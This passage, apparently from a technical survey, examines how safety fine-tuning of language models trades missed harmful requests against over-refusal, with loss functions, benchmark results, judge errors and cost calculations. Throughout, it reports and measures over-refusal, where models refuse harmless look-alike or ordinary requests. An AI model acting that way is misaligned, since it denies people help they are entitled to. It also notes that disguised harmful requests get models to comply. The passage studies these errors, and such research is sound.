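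If every request had the same 17.5% chance of refusal, all four answers would be refusals only about 0.1% of the time (0.175⁴). The actual loss was 9%, so refusals were concentrated in requests that the model refused almost every time. The filter therefore removed the worst cases of over-refusal. Sampling again with an instruction to help, or writing the answers by hand, would keep these requests in the data.

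As the earlier results showed, choosing the hardest half of the harmful requests reduces harmful compliance but increases over-refusal. The size of the trade differs between the two models, here trained with an equal number of look-alikes:

| Model | Harmful compliance, random half | Harmful compliance, hardest half | Over-refusal, random half | Over-refusal, hardest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.9% | 5.1% | 30.0% | 49.0% |
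| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.8% | 3.4% | 52.4% | 66.2% |

On the 8B model, the hardest half prevented 2.8 more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests but caused 19 more refusals per 100 harmless look-alikes. If both kinds of request were equally common, using the hardest half would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer were at least seven times as bad as a wrong refusal. For the 3B model, the threshold is about four times.

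Gupta and colleagues selected the harmful requests by difficulty, but not the harmless look-alikes. Also selecting the look-alikes that the model refuses most often might offset some of the added caution. Beam's developers collected both harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same data.

### Two ways to continue from WIFA

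Ordinary fine-tuning on WIFA's data left over-refusal high, so Wu and colleagues developed two more training methods. The first, WIFA-Boost, keeps the usual SFT loss and adds a second stage. After training on all 5,750 examples, the model trains again on the 2,250 harmful ones, together with the 500 benign requests in their original form. On Qwen, this lowered over-refusal from 69.7% to 56.0% and left refusal almost unchanged at 63.7%.

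Training on the examples from both stages at once gave 54.0% refusal and 46.8% over-refusal, so the order seems to matter. Wu and colleagues also reversed the stages and got 22.2% refusal and 31.3% over-refusal. They take this as further evidence for their order, but the reversed run may have failed. Its last stage used the same 5,750 examples that had produced 63.6% refusal, yet its refusal rate on each altered set was within about 1 point of the original model's.

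The second route, A-GCRT, changes the loss. It groups the formatted versions of one request and adds a penalty when the model leans towards refusing some and answering others. At each update it samples three versions and gives each a score *s*, measured at the start of the response, just after the restated request. The score is the model's highest raw value for a token that typically starts a refusal, minus its highest for one that typically starts an answer, so a positive score means the model leans towards refusing.

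The first new term is the variance of the *K* scores around their mean *s̄*:

*V* = (1/*K*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²

The second, called a directional anchor, pushes the mean at least a margin *m* to the correct side of zero:

*A* = max(0, *m* − *s̄*) for a harmful request

*A* = max(0, *m* + *s̄*) for a benign request

The total loss is the SFT loss plus λ(*V* + γ*A*), where *V* is the variance of a request's scores across formats, *A* is the anchor loss, and λ and γ are weights. If a harmful request scores 3, 1 and −1 in three formats, the mean is 1 and the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. With a margin of 2, the anchor loss is 2 − 1 = 1. Wu and colleagues used λ = 0.3 and γ = 1, so the two terms would add 0.3 × (2.67 + 1) = 1.1 to the loss.

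Other invented scores show why the loss needs both terms:

| Scores for a harmful request | Mean | Variance | Anchor loss, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1 | 1 | 2.67 | 1 |
| −2, −2, −2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 8, 2, −4 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the model is consistent but leans towards answering every version, and only the anchor penalises this. In the third, the average is high enough but the model leans towards answering one version, and only the variance reveals this. Neither term was enough by itself in tests on Qwen, where over-refusal was 74.5% with the variance alone, 48.7% with the anchor alone and 17.4% with both. Refusal of harmful requests also fell, from 51.2% with the variance alone and 50.6% with the anchor alone to 46.7% with both.

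The score works badly for some safe responses because it uses only the first token, and many of the refusals it is meant to detect begin with "I". A response that gives reasons without a refusal phrase, or a safe completion that opens with helpful advice, could be scored as an answer even though it is the right training target. A developer who trains on such responses would need a different score.

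### Results on three models

These are the results with harmful requests from AdvBench:

| Model | Training | SORRY-Bench refusal | OR-Bench over-refusal | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 22.1% | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| | WIFA-Boost | 63.7% | 56.0% | 20.9% |
| | A-GCRT | 46.7% | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.5% | 30.9% | 14.4% |
| | WIFA-Boost | 46.8% | 64.3% | 16.7% |
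| | A-GCRT | 42.2% | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.2% | 16.1% | 13.3% |
| | WIFA-Boost | 44.1% | 36.9% | 24.1% |
| | A-GCRT | 41.4% | 28.5% | 11.4% |

A-GCRT led to less over-refusal than WIFA-Boost on every model, but also to fewer refusals of harmful requests. Compared with the original models, it reduced Qwen's over-refusal on OR-Bench but increased it on XSTest, and did the reverse for Llama and Mistral. Repeating the experiment with another source of harmful requests gave similar results, except that Mistral no longer improved on XSTest.

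The size of the safety gain is uncertain. Under the main judge, A-GCRT raised Qwen's refusal rate by 24.6 points, of which 17.4 came from the altered set, where the two judges' results differ. Under GPT-4o, the rate rose by 11.2 points, from 48.2% to 59.4%. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell under both judges. On SORRY-Bench's unaltered requests, refusal dropped slightly under the main judge, from 66.4% to 63.4%.

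The evidence that the training carries over to new formats is stronger. On 15 kinds of disguised request absent from training, the average rate of harmful compliance across the three models fell from 47.2% to 9.7% with WIFA-Boost and 12.4% with A-GCRT. On Llama, however, an existing method that trains explicit safety reasoning did better than WIFA-Boost, with higher refusal on SORRY-Bench (54.5%) and lower over-refusal on OR-Bench (52.7%).

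A-GCRT is also sensitive to its margin, which was 5 in the main experiments. On Qwen, over-refusal was 29.3% with a margin of 2.5, 17.4% with 5, 49.4% with 7.5 and 61.3% with 10. Wu and colleagues had fixed the margin before this comparison, so they didn't choose 5 based on these results. But because 5 did so much better than the nearby values, it may not be the right margin for another model.

None of these tests covers requests whose harm depends on the circumstances, but the group loss could suit them. One group might contain several versions of the conversation in which the ex stopped replying, and another might contain several in which she sent an invitation. The variance term would discourage the model from reacting to tone or length, and the anchors would separate the groups. Requests with an unclear aim should have no anchor, because the target response is neither a plain refusal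 nor a full answer.

### What other training objectives add

Chen and colleagues compared standard SFT with a new objective on the same 500 examples: 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 look-alikes. Their method finds the ten main directions in which harmful examples move the parameters and removes them from the look-alikes' gradients. A second term pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful requests and look-alikes.

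| Share of OR-Bench look-alikes answered | Original | SFT | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26% | 66% | 77% |
| Gemma 7B | 62% | 58% | 70% |

The data accounts for most of the improvement on Llama 2. On Gemma, the same data made this result slightly worse with ordinary SFT but improved it with the new objective. Safety scores changed little or improved. The gains may be smaller on newer models or other benchmarks, because the models tested are old and some of the training look-alikes came from OR-Bench itself.

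Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use pairs made of a plain harmful request and a disguised version. A frozen copy of the model reads the plain version while the model in training answers the disguised one. For each token *y*ₜ of that answer, the loss compares two log probabilities:

δₜ = log *p*(*y*ₜ | disguised request) − log *p*_frozen(*y*ₜ | plain request)

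Both probabilities also depend on the tokens already written. If the model starts to comply, the frozen copy gives the complying tokens a low probability, so δ is large and training discourages them. Because the model trains on its own answers, training targets the mistakes it currently makes. The trained model resisted about 99% of attempts by an attacker trained against it. The comparison with SFT is unclear because the paper gives 87% both as the share of attempts that SFT resisted and as the share that succeeded against it. SFT also lowered one model's score on a mathematics test by 28 points, and the new method largely avoided such losses.

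The same researchers also gave the frozen copy a relevant safety fact that the model in training did not have. For implicit requests, a developer could similarly give the frozen copy the annotator's note on what the user probably wants. Benign conversations would need notes too, or the model might learn only to be more suspicious.

A new objective can also look successful in training without changing the model's answers. Menezes and colleagues used DPO to train a model on pairs of refusals and harmful answers. It learned to rank almost every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. DPO rewards a change in relative probability, which may not be enough to change the answer. If a refusal starts with a probability of 0.01% and training makes it 100 times as likely, its probability is still only 1%. DPO worked much better in *Red Queen*, where the models already gave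 safe answers to about half or more of the test conversations. Developers should therefore judge any objective by the answers a model writes, not by its training score.

### What to adjust first

Before setting the proportions or choosing a new loss, the developer should check that harmful and benign examples share topics and formats, and that the target responses reflect the user's aim. Neither step can correct a wrong label, and the group loss would make the damage worse by pushing every version of a harmless request mislabelled as harmful towards refusal.

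Equal numbers of harmful requests and look-alikes are a reasonable starting mixture, since Li et al. and Gupta et al. both got useful results with them. The developer can then try half and twice as many look-alikes, keeping the harmful examples and the number of training steps fixed and filling the remaining steps with ordinary examples. Training each of the three mixtures with three random seeds takes nine runs, which is practical with a few thousand examples and gives some idea of how much of any difference between mixtures is due to chance. Each run needs testing at several checkpoints.

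The model's errors show which data to add. If the model refuses everyday questions, it probably needs more ordinary data. If it answers those but refuses questions about restraining orders, it needs more look-alikes. If it still helps the former partner, the developer should find and add the harmful requests it most often answers, along with the look-alikes it most often refuses.

Changing the loss makes sense only as a last step, if the model still treats versions of the same request differently or over-refuses after training on well-matched data. A-GCRT needs complete groups of examples, and its results can change sharply with the margin. The developer should compare it with ordinary SFT on the same examples, then retest nearby mixture proportions, because the best mixture may differ between losses.

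## Measuring missed harmful requests and over-refusal together

Comparing two training data mixtures or two loss functions requires a test that measures both missed harmful requests and over-refusal. A test with only harmful requests favours the model that refuses more, and a test with only benign requests has the opposite bias. The harmful requests also have to include implicit ones, because a model can refuse nearly every explicit harmful request and still comply with those that are implicit.

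### The test procedure

The developer puts the same requests to the original model and to each trained version, under the same system prompt. Six sets cover the main cases:

| Test set | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit harmful | "Help me stalk my ex." | Whether the model still refuses the obvious cases |
| Implicit harmful | The ex stopped replying. "How do I find out where she lives now?" | Harmful compliance when nobody states the aim |
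| Borderline benign | The ex sent a housewarming invitation. The question is the same. | Over-refusal of look-alikes |
| Ordinary benign | "How do I tell my bank that I've moved?" | Over-refusal in everyday use |
| Types held out of training | Neutral questions with harmful answers, if the training data had none, and benign counterparts | Whether the learning carries over |
| Multi-turn | Either story about the ex, spread over several messages | Whether the model uses earlier turns |

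Each set needs its own result. If a model refuses 98% of 900 explicit requests and 40% of 100 implicit ones, its average is 92%, which hides the failure the training was meant to fix. Averages can also hide differences between groups. In an audit discussed below, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts about various groups of people, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people.

The set of ordinary requests should be the largest, because they make up most real use and models rarely refuse them. A model that refuses none of 300 ordinary requests could still have a true refusal rate of about 1%, or 10,000 wrong refusals per million requests.

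For boundary pairs, it also helps to count how often the model handles both requests correctly. A model that always refuses handles every harmful request correctly but never gets both requests in a pair right, and one that refuses at random gets both right in at most a quarter of pairs on average.

The developer should repeat the whole test after any later fine-tuning, even on harmless data. In the experiment by Gupta, Shah and Zhang, training on ordinary harmless requests alone made the model refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A company that adapts a model for customer service could cause a similar increase in refusals without changing the safety data.

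### What XSTest, OR-Bench and SORRY-Bench measure

Most of the studies discussed so far relied on three public test sets. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) hand-wrote 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that contain alarming words. They then edited these slightly to produce 200 unsafe contrasts, such as a question about killing a person. The set is good for testing whether a model reacts to single words.

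Every XSTest prompt is one English sentence, and the unsafe ones mostly state their aim, so a model can do well without using any context. Röttger and colleagues themselves point out that failing the test shows a weakness but passing it doesn't prove a general strength. The test has also become easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of the safe questions.

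OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 borderline benign prompts in ten categories. A language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each into five meant to be harmless, and three other models voted on which to keep. The benchmark also includes about 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. Many studies use only its hard subset, roughly 1,000 prompts that were each refused by at least three leading models of the time.

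Some of those refusals may have been correct. In a check against expert labels, the voting models let through 16% of the harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues calculate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts kept, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, could therefore be harmful. Good models tend to refuse such prompts, so the hard subset probably contains a higher proportion of them than the full set, and a small amount of the "over-refusal" measured there may not be an error.

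*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures only missed harmful requests. It has 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and rewords each in 20 ways, including misspellings and other languages. It has no benign requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Many developers also want their models to help with a few of the topics, such as legal advice and political campaigning. With ten requests per topic, a single answer changes a topic's score by 10 points.

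Combining the sets only partly solves the problem. All of SORRY-Bench's original requests are commands, and all of XSTest's are questions, so a model that refused commands and answered questions would seem to distinguish harmful from benign requests very well. None of the three sets includes the same question after two different conversations, which is needed to test the examples of the former partner and the sister.

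### Paired conversations in MTMCS-Bench

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, January 2026) comes closer. It contains 12,032 three-turn dialogues about everyday photographs, with text-only versions that describe the scene. The dialogues come in pairs that differ only in the user's intent. In escalation pairs, the first two turns are identical, and the last reveals a harmful purpose in one dialogue and a protective purpose in the other. In context-switch pairs, the first turn sets the purpose and the later questions stay nearly the same.

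The benchmark measures three things. The model picks the user's intent from four descriptions, and a judge model scores its answers from 1 to 5 for safety in the harmful dialogues and for helpfulness in the benign ones. These are some results for the escalation type:

| Model | Intent correct, harmful | Intent correct, benign | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.8% | 92.5% | 3.40 | 3.82 |
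| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7% | 77.3% | 4.32 | 3.45 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 49.0% | 93.4% | 2.42 | 3.59 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right about equally often, but GPT-5.2 more often missed a harmful intent, while Opus 4.5 more often failed to recognise a benign one. Qwen3-VL 8B missed half of the harmful intents but recognised nearly all of the benign ones.

All three models were better at recognising harm in the context-switch type, where the user states the harmful aim at the start. In the former partner's conversation, the user never states it. MTMCS-Bench therefore tests whether a model keeps track of an explicit aim or detects one that emerges in the last question. It doesn't test whether circumstances alone can change the model's answer to the same question. These models are also at least a generation old. The judge, GPT-5-mini, comes from the same company as GPT-5.2, although Liu and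 colleagues checked its scores against human scores.

### Discrimination and readiness to refuse

A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising them or just more willing to refuse. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately, using the danger score and cut-off described earlier. It assumes that the scores of harmful and benign requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Discrimination, *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres, and a lower *c* means the model refuses more readily.

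If *H* is the share of harmful requests refused and *F* the share of benign ones refused, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(90%) is 1.28. Shares below 50% give negative values, and because the curve is symmetric, *z*(10%) is −*z*(90%), or −1.28.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones. Its *d*′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. After more training it refuses 90% and 20%, which gives 1.28 + 0.84, again 2.12:

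| | Harmful refused | Benign refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Only the cut-off moved | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Better discrimination | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

The developer could have got the result in the second row by making the original model more cautious. If the cut-off were moved the other way, until the model refused 1% of benign requests, the model would refuse only 42% of harmful ones.

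The value of *d*′ depends on the requests as well as the model. If the same model refuses 80% of harmful requests but only 1% of everyday ones, its *d*′ against everyday requests is 3.17. For implicit requests, the fair comparison is with matched benign examples. Small test sets make *d*′ imprecise. With 200 harmful and 250 benign requests, a *d*′ of 2.12 has a margin of error of about 0.3.

If the tester counts only refusals, a safe completion is scored as a miss. For example, a model that gives the former partner advice about court papers but withholds the address would be marked as having failed. *H* and *F* are better defined as the shares of requests for which the model withheld the help that would do harm, judged from the content of the answer.

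### What system prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth used this method to show that system prompts mainly move the cut-off. They wrote 72 system prompts covering eight aims, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests, at three levels of detail. They then tested ten open models on 600 harmful and 250 benign requests under each system prompt.

The average *c* was 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 under those that stressed refusing. For a model with a typical *d*′ of 2.37, that drop in *c* would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81% and of benign ones from about 4% to 7%. Average *d*′ varied less, from 2.25 to 2.46 across the eight aims. More detailed instructions also lowered *c*, from 0.51 to 0.36, but did not reliably change *d*′.

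Differences between models were far larger, with *d*′ ranging from 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra had 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.88. But these three commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests, and only eight of the 28 given to all models were harmful. The order of the three could easily change with other requests.

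The study also measured only outright refusals, so clarifying questions and safe help counted the same as full compliance. The judge saw the answer without the request. This would not work for implicit requests, because advice on finding an address looks the same whoever asked for it.

In MTMCS-Bench, however, one protective system prompt raised Qwen3-VL 8B's safety score in escalation dialogues from 2.42 to 3.74 out of 5, while helpfulness stayed almost the same (3.59 and 3.57). In context-switch dialogues, both scores rose. These scores can't be converted into *d*′, but if the prompt had only shifted the model's cut-off for refusing, helpfulness should have fallen. A well-chosen prompt may therefore improve discrimination in some models, even if most prompts don't.

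### Both errors across open models

Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, published in May, measured both errors in 21 open models, according to the text, though the results table lists 22. They used OR-Bench, XSTest, a set of hateful and harmless statements about social groups (ToxiGen), and a set of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia (BOLD). That produced more than 7.1 million answers. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

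| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The models' ranking depends on which error is measured. DeepSeek-R1 7B was among the best models for over-refusal and the worst for harmful compliance. Qwen 2.5 32B did very well on both, and Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both. Models from the same family tended to have similar error rates.

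Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between answering harmful requests and refusing benign ones (*r* = −0.03), and conclude that the two errors are effectively independent. That conclusion is too strong because the result depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the published OR-Bench rates give a correlation of about −0.4, so models that refused more benign requests tended to answer fewer harmful ones.

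In 2024, Cui and colleagues found a much stronger trade-off, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. They used the hard subset and counted every harmful prompt that a model answered, whereas Hasan and Biswas used the full set and counted only answers with harmful content. In both studies, some models make fewer errors of one kind than other models do without making more of the other kind, so the trade-off doesn't always hold.

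The audit's XSTest rates look too low, apparently because they were calculated over all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe or 200 unsafe ones. Every published rate matches a whole number of prompts out of 450, but many don't match a whole number out of 250 or 200. With the right totals, over-refusal for Llama 3 8B would be 7.6% instead of 4.2%, and harmful compliance for DeepSeek-R1 7B would be 28% instead of 12.4%.

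### How automated judges mislead

Hasan and Biswas had two models judge the answers. The judges' over-refusal rates were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.99), but their harmful compliance rates were not (*r* = 0.36). One judge put harmful compliance for Llama 3.1 8B at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Hasan and Biswas report that a person checked 50 XSTest answers on which the judges disagreed, and sided with one judge 47 times and the other 41 times. These counts add up to more than 50, so they can't both be right if the judges disagreed on all 50 answers, and the check doesn't settle which judge is better.

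Small rates are especially sensitive to a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge detects 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 5%, the judge reports

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 5.9%

If training reduces the true rate to 1%, the judge reports 2.8%. Harmful answers have become five times rarer, but the reported rate has only halved, because most of the answers the judge now flags are safe. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this by subtracting the 2% from the reported rate and dividing the result by 0.78, the difference between the two rates. Estimating those error rates requires people to label a sample of answers, including some the judge marked safe.

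Automatic judges also miss partial refusals. Three XSTest authors read the answers that Llama 2 70B, run with its original system prompt, gave to the 250 safe questions. They classified 38% as full refusals and 22% as partial. GPT-4, given the same definitions, classified 30% as full refusals and 6% as partial. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" flagged 48% in total. When applied to GPT-4's answers, the search also flagged one that began by expressing sympathy about a dead hamster. Both automatic methods still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating rates.

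*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) reports a more troubling error in guard models, the classifiers that developers often use as judges. Many of them treat a refusal phrase as evidence that an answer is safe, even when the rest of the answer is harmful. The paper traces this to the training labels. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labelled "unharmful", so a guard model can learn to judge an answer by its wording instead of its content.

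This mistake biases results in favour of safety fine-tuning. A model trained on fixed refusals will use refusal phrases more often, so its score from the judge may improve even if the model still goes on to help. López-Ávila and colleagues relied on the WildGuard classifier, which was trained on WildGuardMix.

Guard models trained on a dataset with more varied safe responses, including explanations and offers of other help, made the mistake much less often. Feng and colleagues also reduced it by about 79% in seven guard models by switching off a small share of each model's components, with little change in ordinary accuracy. SORRY-Bench avoids the problem by counting an answer that apologises and then helps as compliance. It used more than 7,000 human judgements to train a 7-billion-parameter judge, which agreed with people about as well as much larger models did.

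### What developers report

OpenAI says in the safety overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, including in serious cases where the risk comes from context rather than an explicit request. A drop in both errors at once is good evidence that a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

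OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its adversarial cybersecurity tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure missed harmful requests but not over-refusal. If the only change were a lower threshold for refusing, a model that used to refuse 1% of similar benign requests would now refuse about 12%. The overview's claim about harmless requests makes such an increase unlikely for Astra in general, but cybersecurity could be an exception.

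In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity cases in its coding tool, but also over-refuses more on them. A lower cut-off for refusing would produce this pattern, though the model may also have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

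Google DeepMind reports safety results as changes from one model to the next. According to *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, violations of the company's text safety policies rose by 1.17 percentage points from Gemini 3.6 Flash, with "low unjustified refusals". For an earlier model, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives a rise of 0.10%, which it describes as non-egregious. Readers can't calculate *d*′ from these changes without the starting rates. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, so neither result describes the company's current best model.

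Some of the refusals users see may not come from the model itself. Claude Fable 5 runs with separate classifiers that can hand a request to a less capable model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, outside testers found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of one benchmark of long agent tasks, sometimes because the system misclassified science questions as risky biology or cybersecurity.

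Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that reduced these handovers for biology by about 85% in the company's tests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the classifiers will still block some benign uses because it chose a wider safety margin for the model's stronger cybersecurity skills. A developer should therefore test the model alone, to learn what the training did, and then the complete system, to learn what users get. The developer also has to decide whether a handover counts as a refusal, since the user still receives an answer.

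### Weighing the errors in real traffic

Error rates on test sets don't show how many people each error affects. Imagine a service that receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are implicit and harmful, 50,000 are borderline and benign, and the rest are ordinary. All the numbers here are invented. New training raises the share of implicit harmful requests that the model catches from 40% to 80%, and over-refusal of borderline requests from 5% to 15%:

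| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit harmful requests caught | 400 | 800 | +400 |
| Borderline benign requests refused | 2,500 | 7,500 | +5,000 |
| *d*′ | 1.39 | 1.88 | +0.49 |

The model has become better at telling the two groups apart, but it has also become quicker to refuse. Under the equal-width model, the old version would have caught about 640 harmful requests if the developer had let its over-refusal rise to 15%. So about 240 of the 400 extra catches come from the moved cut-off and 160 from telling the groups apart better. If the developer could return the new version to 5% over-refusal, it would still catch about 590, which is 190 more than the old version caught at the same rate.

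The new version currently refuses 12.5 more harmless requests for every extra harmful request it stops. It is the better choice only if an average harmful answer is more than 12.5 times as bad as an average wrong refusal. A developer who thinks it is 30 times as bad, as in the earlier decision rule, should use the new version, but one who thinks it is only five times as bad should keep the old one.

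The break-even point depends on how common harmful requests are. If there were 200 instead of 1,000, the new version would stop 80 more, and a harmful answer would have to be 62.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal to break even. With 5,000, a ratio of 2.5 would be enough. The developer won't know the true number because implicit requests are hard to recognise. The calculation should therefore be repeated with a low and a high estimate. If the refusal rate among the remaining 949,000, which are ordinary requests, rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, that would add about 3,800 wrong refusals and raise the break-even ratio for 1,000 harmful requests to 22.

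Wrong refusals, like harmful answers, vary in how much damage they do. Refusing the user with the housewarming invitation wastes a minute, but refusing someone who needs a restraining order could endanger them. A developer should therefore work out a separate break-even ratio for each category of harm, with advice from people who know that category well.

Safe completions reduce the damage from both errors. If partial help does 10% of the harm of full compliance and loses 40% as much value as a refusal, as assumed earlier, the break-even ratio falls from 12.5 to about 5.6. The developer should choose an acceptable ratio before testing the new version, because it is easy to find one afterwards that justifies the model the team already prefers.
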